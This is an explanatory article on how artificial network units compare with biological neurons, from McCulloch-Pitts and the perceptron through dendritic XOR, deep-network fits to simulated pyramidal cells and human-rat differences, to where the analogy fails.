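# Artificial units and biological neurons: what each represents, and where the comparison fails

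## What are an artificial unit and a nerve cell, and why were they compared?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that engineers assemble from many small, similar elements and then adjust until it performs a task, such as labelling photographs or continuing a text. Each element, or unit, takes in several numbers and puts out one. A brain contains billions of cells, the neurons, that take in many signals and send out one, and the people who first wrote down the mathematics of a unit meant it as a simplified description of such a cell. Engineering and physiology have since gone their own ways, but researchers in both fields still ask the same thing of a single element: what makes it respond? (Many machine-learning papers call both things "neurons". Here a unit is always the artificial element and a neuron always the cell.)

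### One unit

A unit computes

y = f(w·x + b)

where x is the list of inputs and w is a list of weights, one for each input. The product w·x is the sum of every input times its weight. The bias b is a constant added to that sum whatever the input. The activation function f turns the total into the output y, which is the unit's activation. In the oldest version f is a step: the unit is on (1) if the total is zero or more, and off (0) otherwise.

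Take the inputs (1, 0, 1), the weights (0.5, −1, 0.8) and a bias of −1. The total is 0.5 + 0 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.3, so the unit is on. Switch on the second input as well and the total drops to −0.7, which turns the unit off. Of the eight possible on-off patterns of three inputs, only the original one turns this unit on, so its weights amount to a small logical statement: "the first and the third, and not the second". (Some statements are beyond any single threshold unit, "one or the other but not both" being the standard case.)

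Most networks today use a graded f. The rectified linear function leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the example would give 0.3 and then 0. The older sigmoid function maps every total to a value between 0 and 1. The function f must be nonlinear, because a stack of weighted sums is itself one weighted sum, and the extra layers would add nothing.

### One neuron

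Signals reach a neuron at its synapses, the contacts where the branches of other cells end on it. Excitatory synapses make the neuron more likely to fire, and inhibitory synapses make it less likely. Many synapses are on the dendrites, the branches that receive inputs, and their effects spread along the membrane towards the cell body, where they combine. The neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse, if the combined voltage change reaches a threshold at the base of the axon, the cell's outgoing fibre. The spike travels down the axon without weakening to the synapses on the next cells.

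Rosenblatt, the psychologist who invented the perceptron, knew how much biological detail he was leaving out. His *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962) describes the neuron as physiologists then understood it. The outside of a resting neuron is 70 to 100 millivolts positive relative to the inside. A spike travels at roughly 10 to 100 metres per second, depending on the thickness of the fibre, and the cell cannot fire again for about a millisecond afterwards. One incoming spike causes only a partial, fading change in voltage, so several must arrive close together in time, or at different places on the cell at once, to set off a new spike. Rosenblatt also reported that patches of membrane on the same cell respond differently, and that repeated spikes at a synapse can raise or lower its sensitivity.

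In the usual comparison, an input stands for activity arriving from another cell, and a weight stands for the strength of a synapse, positive if it excites and negative if it inhibits. The sum of the weighted inputs stands for what happens in the dendrites and cell body. The bias is the threshold with its sign reversed, so a unit with a bias of −1 turns on when its weighted inputs add up to at least 1. Activation stands for firing rate, the number of spikes per second, but only in a graded unit. A step unit's activation of 1 is closer to a single spike. Firing rate also leaves out when the spikes occurred within the second.

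### A logical element, then a learning machine

McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Pitts, a young logician, were the first to idealise the cell as an on-off element of this kind. Their paper *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943) makes five assumptions. A neuron either fires or does not. It fires when a fixed number of its excitatory synapses are active within a short window, regardless of earlier activity and of where on the cell those synapses sit. The only delay that matters is the one at the synapse. One active inhibitory synapse prevents firing. The wiring never changes. The model has no weights, so a stronger connection is represented by several synapses from the same cell. The unit in the example above fits the model exactly, with two excitatory inputs, a required count of two, and one inhibitory input.

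The idealisation made it possible to describe neurons with logic, because if a neuron can only fire or stay silent, its firing can stand for a statement that is true or false. Years earlier, one of the two men had come to see each response as "factually equivalent to a proposition which proposed its adequate stimulus". McCulloch and Pitts proved that every network without loops computes some combination of "and", "or", "not" and time delays. They also proved the converse, that any such combination has a network that computes it, provided the statement is false when nothing is firing.

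McCulloch and Pitts illustrated their model with an illusion of touch. A cold object that touches the skin briefly feels warm, but one that stays there feels only cold. In their network, a "heat" neuron fires if the warmth receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier and was silent at the step after that. A "cold" neuron fires only if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. The network reproduces the illusion, but they pointed out that different assumptions about the receptors would give a different network with the same result. The example therefore shows only that such a circuit could exist, not that the skin and brain contain it.

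McCulloch and Pitts claimed that knowing the network would provide everything psychology could hope to achieve. The smallest element of mental life, which they called a psychon, "can be no less than the activity of a single neuron", and they argued that because this activity is a proposition, every mental event is about something. Real nerve nets change with experience, but the paper replaces them with fixed nets that behave equivalently. They warned that this equivalence is formal and does not explain what happens in the tissue. They also showed that their results would be the same, apart from timing, if inhibition only raised a neuron's threshold instead of preventing it from firing. The psychon has less support, because it follows from the all-or-none assumption and the paper reports no recording from any neuron that would test it.

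Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, thought that refining such logic diagrams would never produce a theory of the brain. The diagrams needed precise wiring, but he believed the important networks of a newborn brain were largely random. His perceptron, a "hypothetical nervous system, or machine", therefore starts with random connections and learns. Points on an artificial retina send signals to association units, each of which fires if its excitatory inputs minus its inhibitory inputs reach a threshold. The association units drive response units, which suppress one another until one dominates.

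In Rosenblatt's 1958 paper, learning changes a single "value" for each association unit, the potency of the impulses it sends out, rather than a separate weight on each connection. The usual summary, that Rosenblatt added learned weights, is therefore only broadly right. In the simplest version, a unit's value rises by one per unit of time while it is active and does not fall afterwards, so the response that won before receives stronger impulses when the same stimulus reappears. The machine that Rosenblatt's team built soon afterwards did have adjustable weights between association and response units, which were potentiometers turned by electric motors. In the modern perceptron rule, every input has its own weight, and the weights change only when the output is wrong.

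Rosenblatt claimed that six measurable quantities, including the threshold and the number of connections per unit, were enough to predict learning curves. He called this the first completed bridge between biophysics and psychology, though he conceded that the theory was too primitive to rival existing theories of human learning. He found that a perceptron could learn to name the colour of an object on the left, but that identifying "the object left of the square", which requires relating two things, was generally too hard. His evidence came from mathematics and simulation on an IBM 704 computer, which can confirm how perceptrons learn but not that brains learn the same way. Four years later, he still insisted that a perceptron is "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition", while denying that it was a detailed copy of any nervous system.

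The founders disagreed about how much a single element matters. For McCulloch and Pitts, one neuron's firing amounts to a statement about the world. Rosenblatt expected memory to be spread so widely that removing some association units would slightly weaken everything the perceptron had learned without erasing any particular memory. By 1962 he was arguing that nobody had shown an individual nerve cell to have a psychological function such as memory or awareness, and that such functions presumably belong to the organisation of the network.

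### Layers, training and where the units sit

Modern networks arrange their units in layers. The first layer receives the raw input, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image. Each later layer receives the activations of the one before, and the last layer produces the answer. The layers in between are called hidden layers. Training sets the weights, which start at random values, using a loss, a single number that is large when the network's answers are bad. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, in one pass from the last layer back to the first. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

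The example unit can illustrate a single training step. With the rectified linear function, its output was 0.3. Suppose the right answer was 1 and the loss is half the squared error, or 0.245. The slope of the loss for each weight is the error, −0.7, times that weight's input. The slope is therefore −0.7 for the first and third weights and the bias, and zero for the second weight, whose input was off. Subtracting a tenth of its slope from each gives weights of 0.57, −1 and 0.87 and a bias of −0.93. The output rises to 0.51 and the loss falls to about 0.12. This would not work with a step function, because its slope is zero on both sides of the threshold. The procedure never specifies what a hidden unit should respond to, so whatever it comes to respond to is a by-product of lowering the loss.

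In a convolutional network, which is designed for images, each unit receives only a small patch of the picture or of the previous layer. A patch of three by three pixels in a colour image holds 27 numbers, so a unit that receives it has 27 weights and a bias. Copies of this unit, all with the same weights, cover the whole picture and together form a channel. In papers on these networks, "single unit" sometimes means the whole channel and sometimes one copy at one position, so the number of units depends on which meaning is used.

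Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Attention layers update a token's vector with information from other tokens, in proportions that the network computes for each text. They alternate with feed-forward layers, which work on one token at a time. Each hidden unit in a feed-forward layer takes the token's vector as the input x in y = f(w·x + b), and its activation y sets how much of a fixed vector the layer adds to the token's vector. Researchers usually mean one of these units when they refer to a single "neuron" in a language model. In many recent models the unit multiplies two weighted sums together, so the formula describes it only roughly.

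### Responding to something and representing it

The terms for describing what a neuron or unit responds to come from physiology. Selectivity is the degree to which it responds to some inputs more than to others. Tuning is how its response varies with a property of the input. Suppose a neuron fires 40 spikes per second to a vertical bar, 20 to a slanted one and 5 to a horizontal one. Its tuning for orientation peaks at vertical. One common index of selectivity divides the difference between the best and worst responses by their sum, which here gives 35/45, or about 0.78. The receptive field is the part of the input, such as a region of skin or of the visual field, where a change can alter the response. Experimenters have to measure a neuron's receptive field, but in a convolutional network the design sets the outer limit of each unit's receptive field. This limit widens from layer to layer.

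None of these terms covers what the rest of the system does with the response, which is the main difficulty with the word "represents". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the word's meanings in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science into three levels. At the lowest, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a firing rate or an activation need only depend statistically on the property, as your heart rate depends on your excitement. A stricter sense requires that the system could use the information, meaning that it bears on the system's goals or that later stages can readily extract it. Researchers often test for ready extraction by trying to recover the information with a weighted sum of the responses. The retina's output, for example, contains the identity of the object in view, but a weighted sum could not recover it. The strictest sense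 requires that the system actually use the information, so that the state affects later processing or behaviour.

Baker and colleagues hold that different research projects need different senses, so they do not treat the strict ones as more correct. But the loose sense gives no reason to prefer one description of what a neuron represents to another. For example, some neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a neuron carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a scrap of texture. The loose sense also doesn't account for mistakes. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches to the wrong side, although their visual system carries as much information about the scene as anyone else's.

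A unit's activity can correlate perfectly with a pattern even when the rest of the network does not use it. If the example unit's outgoing weights were all zero, it would still turn on for exactly one pattern, so recordings would show perfect selectivity, but deleting it would change nothing. Trained networks are less extreme, but *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022), which compared hidden units by what drives them and by what they affect downstream, concluded that these two views of representation do not necessarily align there either. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a sceptical review of the machine-learning literature, found that units said to represent a human concept often respond to it only weakly and do not share its functional role. Neuroscientists have also used the word "representation" loosely. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions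 of representation in neuroscience* (2024) separates four kinds of relation between features, neural responses and their downstream effects, and proposes that researchers explain how their analyses estimate each one.

Recording can establish that the activity of a unit or neuron correlates with a property, but showing that the system uses the information requires an intervention, such as silencing the unit or neuron (an ablation) and looking for a change. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous, because other units may carry the same information and compensate for the loss. This would happen in Rosenblatt's perceptron, because its memory is spread over many association units.

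## How much can one nerve cell compute that one artificial unit cannot?

The statement "one or the other but not both", called exclusive-or or XOR, is beyond any single threshold unit, and the proof is short. Give the unit two inputs, each either 0 or 1, with weights w₁ and w₂ and a bias b, and count it as on when its total is above zero. (Counting a total of exactly zero as on, as in the earlier example, makes no difference to the argument.) To compute XOR, the unit must meet four conditions:

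- on for the first input alone: w₁ + b > 0
- on for the second input alone: w₂ + b > 0
- off for no input: b ≤ 0
- off for both inputs: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, so no weights and bias can satisfy both. Graded units have the same limit. The activation of a rectified linear or sigmoid unit never falls as its total rises, so testing whether the activation exceeds a given level is equivalent to testing whether the total exceeds some threshold. This only shifts the bias, and the same contradiction follows.

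A network of three units can compute XOR. One hidden unit turns on when at least one input is active (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 > 0), and another turns on only when both are (x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 > 0). An output unit with weights of 1 and −1 on these two and a bias of −0.5 then turns on when exactly one input is active. A single unit can also compute XOR if its activation function is changed so that it is on only when its total lies between 0.5 and 1.5. With both weights at 1 and no bias, the total equals the number of active inputs, so the unit turns on only when exactly one input is active. A single neuron could therefore compute XOR if some part of it responded less when its input grew.

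### A dendritic spike that weakens as its input grows

Pyramidal neurons are the most common excitatory cells in the cerebral cortex. A long apical dendrite rises from the cell body towards the surface of the brain and ends in a tuft of branches, while shorter basal dendrites spread around the base of the cell body. Anatomists divide the cortex into six layers, numbered from the surface down, which are unrelated to the layers of an artificial network.

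*Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues, 2020) reports recordings from pyramidal neurons in slices of human cortex removed during surgery for epilepsy or tumours. The researchers placed one electrode at the cell body and another on the apical dendrite. A steady voltage shrank by about 63 per cent for every 195 micrometres it travelled towards the cell body. The cell bodies lay about 850 micrometres below the surface of the cortex on average, so without amplification, an input to the tuft, the dendrite's branches near the surface, would barely change the voltage at the cell body.

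When Gidon and colleagues injected current far out on the dendrite, the dendrite often fired spikes of its own. A toxin that blocks sodium channels, on which ordinary spikes depend, left these dendritic spikes intact in four cells, and a blocker of calcium channels abolished them in five others. The calcium spikes were tallest, about 44 millivolts on average, when the current only just reached threshold, and they shrank as it grew, whereas ordinary spikes at the cell body have the same height however strong the current. On the curve the team fitted to 12 dendrites, less than a tenth of the spike's height would remain at double the threshold current.

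Calcium spikes triggered spikes at the cell body in 17 of 37 cells and stayed in the dendrite in the other 20. Of 12 cells whose repeated calcium spikes triggered output, four fired less when the dendritic current increased. One of them fired at 260 and 275 picoamperes but not at weaker or stronger currents.

The recordings show a dendrite that responds best to a narrow range of current from an electrode at a single point, but Gidon and colleagues demonstrated XOR on two inputs only in a computer model. They gave a digitally reconstructed cell a calcium spike that likewise shrinks when the input is too strong, and attached two pathways of 25 excitatory synapses each. Either pathway alone produced a large dendritic spike, and both together produced a smaller one. Adding 20 inhibitory synapses restored the large spike by cancelling some of the excess excitation.

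Because the modellers built the fall-off into the simulation, XOR follows almost as directly as it does for the element that is on between 0.5 and 1.5. The simulation also shows that a plausible number of synapses on a realistically shaped dendrite can bring the spike into the range XOR requires. The height of the dendritic spike represents the XOR, while the cell body computes "or" or "and" in the scheme that Gidon and colleagues propose. Other neurons would receive the XOR only if the large dendritic spike triggered an output spike and the small one did not. The best evidence that this could happen is the four cells that fired less when the dendritic current was stronger.

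### The pyramidal neuron as a two-layer network

Calcium spikes are not the only reason that dendrites do more than add. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex release glutamate, which acts on two main kinds of receptor. AMPA receptors admit current whenever glutamate binds to them, and the current fades within a few milliseconds. NMDA receptors need a second condition as well. Magnesium ions block their channels until the voltage of the nearby membrane has already risen, and once open they pass current for tens of milliseconds. A standard equation puts the unblocked fraction at

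1 / (1 + 0.28 · e^(−γV))

where V is the local voltage in millivolts and γ sets how steeply the block lifts. With γ at 0.08, the fraction is about 1 per cent at −70 millivolts, 13 per cent at −40 and 42 per cent at −20. Current through the open channels raises the voltage, which unblocks more channels, so enough synapses active together on one stretch of dendrite can set off a local surge, the NMDA spike. Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, compare such dendrites to "and" gates.

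Poirazi and Mel built an account of the whole cell on local effects of this kind. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, they showed in 2003 that predicting the output of a pyramidal neuron takes an artificial network of at least two layers. Each hidden unit stands for a dendritic branch, which adds up its own synapses and passes the sum through a sigmoid. The output unit stands for the cell body, which adds up the branches and applies a threshold. With n₁, n₂ and so on for the weighted sums on the separate branches, s for the sigmoid and g for the threshold, the cell computes

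output = g(a₁·s(n₁) + a₂·s(n₂) + …)

where each a sets how strongly a branch influences the cell body.

An invented example shows what the extra layer adds. Suppose synapses A and B lie on one branch, and C and D on another. A branch contributes 0.2 when one of its synapses is active and 1 when both are, and the cell fires if the total reaches 0.8. A and B together fire the cell, and so do C and D. A with C gives only 0.4, as does B with D, so neither pair fires it. No point neuron, which sums all its inputs at one place, can do this. It would need w_A + w_B + b and w_C + w_D + b to be above zero, but w_A + w_C + b and w_B + w_D + b to be zero or less. The first two expressions have the same sum as the last two, so that sum would have to be both above zero and not above zero, the same contradiction as in the XOR proof. A synapse's position therefore affects what the cell computes, contrary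 to the assumption that McCulloch and Pitts made in 1943.

A two-layer cell with only excitatory inputs still cannot compute XOR, because the output of each step rises with its input and activating another synapse can never turn the cell off. The two-layer account does not predict the response that Gidon and colleagues recorded, which falls as input increases.

The number of branches that can act independently limits how much the second layer adds. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, a modelling study, tested this independence rather than assuming it, by counting how many NMDA spikes a simulated cell can produce at once without their affecting one another. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a review by Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), reports the count as about 25 in human layer 2/3 cells and 14 in rat cells. In a two-layer model,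 a cell with more of these independent subunits can store more input patterns. The count is strict because it includes only simultaneous spikes. NMDA spikes at different moments can use many more branches.

### Fitting a deep network to one simulated cell

*Dendrites and Efficiency* notes that the earlier two-layer studies predicted the average firing rate of a realistic neuron model. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) set the harder target of predicting the millisecond in which a cell fires. They fed random input to a simulated neuron, recorded its output, and trained artificial networks of various sizes to produce the same output from the same input. The size of the smallest network that succeeds is an estimate of how complicated the cell is.

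They first tried the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron, the simplest standard model that produces spikes. Each input spike adds or subtracts a fixed amount of voltage, which then decays with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. When the total reaches a threshold, the cell fires and the voltage resets. The model neuron had 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory synapses, each receiving random spikes at a little over three per second. A network with a single hidden unit was enough to imitate it. This unit received the last 80 milliseconds of activity at all 100 synapses, so it had 8,000 weights. After training, the weights were positive for excitatory synapses and negative for inhibitory ones. They were smaller for earlier inputs, shrinking at the same rate as the model's voltage decays. One artificial unit can therefore imitate this simple neuron if it receives the recent history of its inputs.

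The main target was a layer 5 pyramidal neuron from the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch. An earlier group had reconstructed its shape and built a simulation that divides it into 639 compartments. Each compartment has up to a dozen kinds of ion channel, and a zone on the apical dendrite can fire calcium spikes. Beniaguev and colleagues placed an excitatory synapse, with both AMPA and NMDA receptors, and an inhibitory synapse on every compartment. Random input spikes arrived across the dendrites at rates that drifted up and down. The total input was equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses active once a second and 2,000 inhibitory ones active four times a second. The simulated cell fired about once a second.

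They judged the fit by the area under the curve, or AUC. For every millisecond, the network gives a score for how likely a spike is. Pick at random one millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it did not. The AUC is the probability that the network gave the higher score to the millisecond with the spike. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. (The curve plots the share of spikes caught against the share of false alarms, as the score needed to predict a spike moves from high to low.)

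| Simulated neuron | Network fitted to it | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | One hidden unit | 0.9971 |
| Layer 5 pyramidal, with NMDA receptors | One hidden layer of 128 units | 0.9769 |
| Layer 5 pyramidal, with NMDA receptors | Seven convolutional layers of 128 channels | 0.9911 |
| Layer 5 pyramidal, without NMDA receptors | One hidden layer of 128 units | 0.9913 |

The seven-layer network is a temporal convolutional network. It works like the convolutional networks used for images, except that copies of each unit cover successive stretches of time instead of patches of a picture. It also predicted the voltage at the cell body, accounting for 94.6 per cent of its variation. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the required depth as five to eight layers and confirms that one hidden layer is enough when the simulation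 has no NMDA receptors. Without those receptors, a single hidden unit like the one that had copied the integrate-and-fire model still failed in the 2020 tests, so the cell's other mechanisms also make its behaviour more complex than a point neuron's.

A smaller experiment suggests what the extra units do. Beniaguev and colleagues simulated one branch of a mouse neuron with nine synapses on it. A network with four hidden units reproduced the branch's effect on the cell body. One of the units responded best when the synapses became active in order from the tip of the branch inwards, so the branch is sensitive to the order of its inputs as well as their number.

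An AUC of 0.99 is less impressive than it looks when spikes are this rare, because the cell is silent in about 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. To turn scores into a predicted spike train, the team chose a cut-off with a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent, or roughly two false alarms for every real spike. Some of these may be spikes that the network predicted a millisecond early or late, so the team also compared the timing of the predicted and real spike trains and found a sharp peak at zero delay. The network fits the cell well, but it is not an exact copy.

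### Human cells compared with rat cells

The same laboratory later kept the network fixed and varied the cell. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2025), in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, a preprint whose results appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026, simulated 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons. They trained a temporal convolutional network with three layers of 128 channels on each one. The worse the network predicts a cell's spikes, the more complex they take the cell to be. Their Functional Complexity Index is

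log₁₀(1000(1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000(1 − 0.9))

The denominator is the base-10 logarithm of 100, which is 2. With an AUC of 0.99, the numerator is the logarithm of 1000 × 0.01, or 10, which is 1, so the index is 0.5. An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives an index of 1.

The human cells averaged 0.380 and the rat cells 0.224. The 24 published values range from 0.315 to 0.429 for human cells and from 0.188 to 0.251 for rat cells, so the two groups do not overlap. The team released these values with its trained networks as *FCI neuron TCNs* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 for human cells and 0.997 for rat cells. The fixed network therefore ranks a spike below a silent millisecond about twice as often for a human cell as for a rat cell, though it rarely does so for either.

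Each value depends partly on chance in training. The published figures are each the lowest index from three training runs that started from different random weights. For one rat cell, the three runs gave 0.25, 0.27 and 0.31, the highest of which equals the lowest published human value. But for most of the cells, the gap between the species is much larger than this variation between runs.

To find the source of the gap, Aizenbud and colleagues swapped parts of the simulations. Giving every cell rat synapses narrowed the gap but did not close it, so the shape of the dendrites matters. Giving every cell human synapses raised the index in both species. The simulated human synapses had larger conductances and NMDA receptors that unblock more steeply with voltage. Either change alone made only a slight difference. Among 58 measurements of shape, total dendrite area was the best single predictor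 and accounted for 74 per cent of the variation.

Aizenbud and colleagues also report that 23 of the measurements together explain the index completely, but this is uninformative because a regression with 23 measurements and a constant can fit almost any 24 numbers exactly. The contribution of the synapses depends on the values the modellers assigned to each species, and they cite one study that disputes the difference in NMDA receptors between species. The simulated dendrites also have no voltage-gated sodium or calcium channels, so the human calcium spikes Gidon and colleagues found do not contribute to the result.

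The study shows that, in simulation, the larger dendrites and stronger synapses of human cells make their spikes harder for one kind of network to predict. It did not measure intelligence, though the press release from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of a Single Brain Cell*, links the finding to it. Humans and rats also differ in how many neurons they have, how those neurons are wired and much else, so comparing the two species cannot show that a difference in thinking comes from the single cell.

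### Does the fitted network's depth belong to the cell?

Beniaguev and colleagues called the size of their network an upper bound, since training might have missed a smaller network that does as well. They had tried only fully connected and temporal convolutional networks, as they pointed out, and they released their simulated data so that others could look for something more compact. A popular summary of their work is less careful and holds that one cortical neuron equals a deep network. *In the Spotlight*, an article on the website of the group's institute, says that one cell needs around 600 to 900 artificial point neurons, which agrees with five to seven layers of 128 channels (640 to 896).

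*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of a nerve cell. The model is recurrent, meaning it carries an internal state from each millisecond to the next. This state is a list of memory values, each fading at its own rate. A value with a time constant of 25 milliseconds, for example, loses about 4 per cent per millisecond. At every step, a small network with one hidden layer uses the current synaptic input and the existing memory values to compute how the memory values should change. A weighted sum of the memory values then gives the model's prediction.

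On the same simulated rat cell, this model reached an AUC of 0.991 with about 53,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about 10 million for the convolutional network. A long short-term memory network, an older and widely used kind of recurrent network, needed 266,000. Much of the reduction therefore comes from recurrence rather than from features specific to the new design. A version of the new model that first adds up neighbouring synapses in groups, as branches do in Poirazi and Mel's account, needed 8,000.

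The reason is probably that a neuron has a state and a convolutional network does not. The voltages in a dendrite depend on the input that arrived over the previous tens of milliseconds. A recurrent model can store a summary of that input and update it, whereas a convolutional network has to reconstruct the summary from the raw input for every prediction. Some of the seven layers may therefore make up for the network's lack of memory. "Five to eight layers" describes the convolutional networks that worked rather than a property of the cell.

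The required depth also depends on how close a fit one demands. The network with one hidden layer already reached 0.977 on the full cell, and anyone satisfied with that would conclude that one layer is enough. The 0.991 that Spieler and colleagues adopted as "sufficiently good" is the level the deep network had reached, and there is no biological reason to choose it. Aizenbud and colleagues don't need a cut-off, because they report the error of one fixed network. They concede that the numbers depend on the network chosen, though the ranking of a subset of cells stayed almost the same with two-layer and seven-layer networks.

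Parameter count isn't a neutral measure either. The single unit that copied the integrate-and-fire model had 8,000 weights because it received 80 milliseconds of history from each of 100 synapses. The most compact model of the pyramidal cell has about as many parameters but handles 1,278 synapses.

The compact models refute the idea that one pyramidal cell computes as much as a large deep network, but a single artificial unit still cannot reproduce the cell. Spieler and colleagues needed about 20 memory values, and their fit became much worse when they removed the hidden layer, so the model needs both memory and nonlinear combination of inputs.

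A neuron may also lack the abilities of a deep network that copies its behaviour. Engineers can adjust every weight in a seven-layer network, but Beniaguev and colleagues propose that changes at a neuron's synapses correspond to changes in the first layer only. In their account, the later layers represent the physics of the cell, and their weights stay fixed. If so, a neuron could compute only the functions it can reach by adjusting its synapses, a much smaller set than a trainable network of the same size could learn. The cell would still need a way to find useful synaptic settings, and learning rules based on dendrites are attempts to explain how it might do so.

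### Do living neurons use this capacity?

The fitted networks imitate simulations, which could themselves be inaccurate. The simulations may leave out mechanisms that matter, as the models with no active channels in their dendrites do, or include effects that rarely occur in a living brain. Aizenbud and colleagues say that accurate models of active dendrites, checked against experiments, are still quite rare.

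The inputs are artificial too. Random spikes scattered evenly over the dendrites sample a wide range of what a cell can do, but the inputs a real cell receives may produce only a small part of that range, which a simpler network might describe well enough. Random input could also understate the cell's complexity. If synapses that tend to be active together lie close together on real dendrites, NMDA spikes could be more frequent in life than in the simulation. The abstract of *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* reports that the fitted network still worked on inputs far outside its training range. This is evidence that the network copies the simulation well, but it doesn't show which inputs a neuron receives in an animal.

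Conditions in the living brain also change what dendrites can do. Most synapses in a slice are quiet, but in an active brain, background input keeps many channels open, and current leaks out through them. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* points out that this affects how many independent NMDA spikes a cell can produce, so the counts of 25 and 14 may not hold in an awake person or rat. Gidon and colleagues cite two studies that observed dendritic spikes in living rodents, at more than 200 per second and without matching spikes at the cell body. The calcium spikes they report themselves come only from human tissue in a dish, and they knew of no description of the same kind of spike in the cortical neurons of other mammals.

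To test what a cell could do at best, Beniaguev and colleagues suggest using the fitted network to find synaptic settings that make the simulated neuron classify handwritten digits or sounds. Success would show that such settings exist, but not that any brain uses them. To show that a brain does, experimenters would need to know which synapses are active while an animal perceives or acts, and to show that disabling the nonlinear effects in the cell's dendrites changes its output and, preferably, the animal's behaviour. The institute's article leaves to future work the question of which of these capabilities the brain uses.

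## Where else does the analogy break down, and what survives?

Besides dendrites, the formula for a unit leaves out time. An image network computes each activation once per picture, while a neuron fires at particular moments, and the experimenter has to choose a window in which to count the spikes. The count can hide differences in timing that determine whether the receiving neuron fires. For example, in an integrate-and-fire neuron with a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a threshold of 2, where each incoming spike adds 1 to the voltage, four spikes 50 milliseconds apart never raise the voltage above about 1.09. If they are 5 milliseconds apart, the third raises it to about 2.39, past the threshold. Over a window of 200 milliseconds, both trains have a firing rate of 20 per second, yet only the second makes the cell fire. Anyone who recorded only the rate would conclude that the sending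 neuron responded identically in the two cases. Patel and colleagues also list several brain rhythms that help distant regions to coordinate, from theta (4 to 8 cycles per second) to gamma (30 to 100), and a count over a whole second mixes spikes from every phase of these rhythms.

A biological neuron's spike count also varies when the stimulus stays the same, whereas a trained network normally gives the same activation for the same input, apart from rounding. If spikes follow Poisson statistics, a common first approximation, a stimulus that evokes 10 spikes on average produces counts with a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2. Averaging 25 trials cuts the uncertainty in the mean to about 0.6 of a spike. A neuron's tuning curve is an average of this kind, but the animal has to act on a single trial and must rely on many neurons at once. Some of the variation may also be a response to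 something nobody measured, such as the animal's own movement.

Neurons also differ in how long their activity persists. Cavanagh, Hunt and Kennerley (2020), in *A Diversity of Intrinsic Timescales Underlie Neural Computations*, review recordings from macaques in the second or so before each trial of a task began. Researchers split this period into 50-millisecond bins and calculated how strongly the spike count in one bin correlated with the count in a later one. For most neurons the correlation falls roughly as e^(−t/τ), where t is the gap between bins and τ is the neuron's intrinsic timescale. After 200 milliseconds, 14 per cent of the correlation remains if τ is 100 milliseconds, and 61 per cent if τ is 400. Neurons within one region vary widely in τ. In the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the frontal lobe above the eyes, neurons with long timescales kept signalling the value of the monkey's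 chosen option until the outcome arrived. What such a neuron represents depends on how long after the event researchers measure it. Units in a feedforward network have no intrinsic timescale, though units in a recurrent network can have one.

A neuron's later activity may also reflect feedback. Higher areas of the cortex send connections back to lower ones, so a visual neuron can respond first to an edge and, a tenth of a second later, to whether the edge belongs to an object the animal is attending to. In a feedforward network, later layers cannot affect earlier ones during the same pass. A language model receives each token it generates as new input, so its later layers can influence earlier ones in the next pass, but only through the choice of token.

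### Signs, cell types and chemical state

An artificial unit can have both positive and negative outgoing weights, but neurons broadly obey Dale's principle, under which a cell's outgoing synapses are either all excitatory or all inhibitory. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, explain that this is because a neuron releases either glutamate, which excites, or GABA, which inhibits. Some neurons release more than one transmitter, so the principle has exceptions. It doesn't limit incoming weights, since a neuron receives both kinds of synapse.

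A brain needs at least two neurons to do what one artificial unit does with outgoing weights of 1 and −1. An excitatory neuron can drive the first target directly and also excite an inhibitory neuron, which suppresses the second. Both neurons then respond to the same feature, so an experimenter who finds them has found the equivalent of one artificial unit. Learning also differs, because gradient descent can change a weight's sign, whereas an excitatory synapse does not ordinarily become inhibitory.

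The units in a layer usually share one formula and differ only in their weights, but cortical neurons come in types with different shapes, connections and firing patterns. *Distinct roles of neuronal phenotypes during neurofeedback adaptation* (2026) reports a task in which a decoder turned neural activity into an output and the experimenters then rotated that mapping. Neurons with narrow spikes, which are probably inhibitory, contributed more to the decoder's output than neurons with broad spikes and were more engaged during learning. The narrow-spiking neurons also fire faster, so they have more influence on a simple average of activity across cells that haven't been sorted by type.

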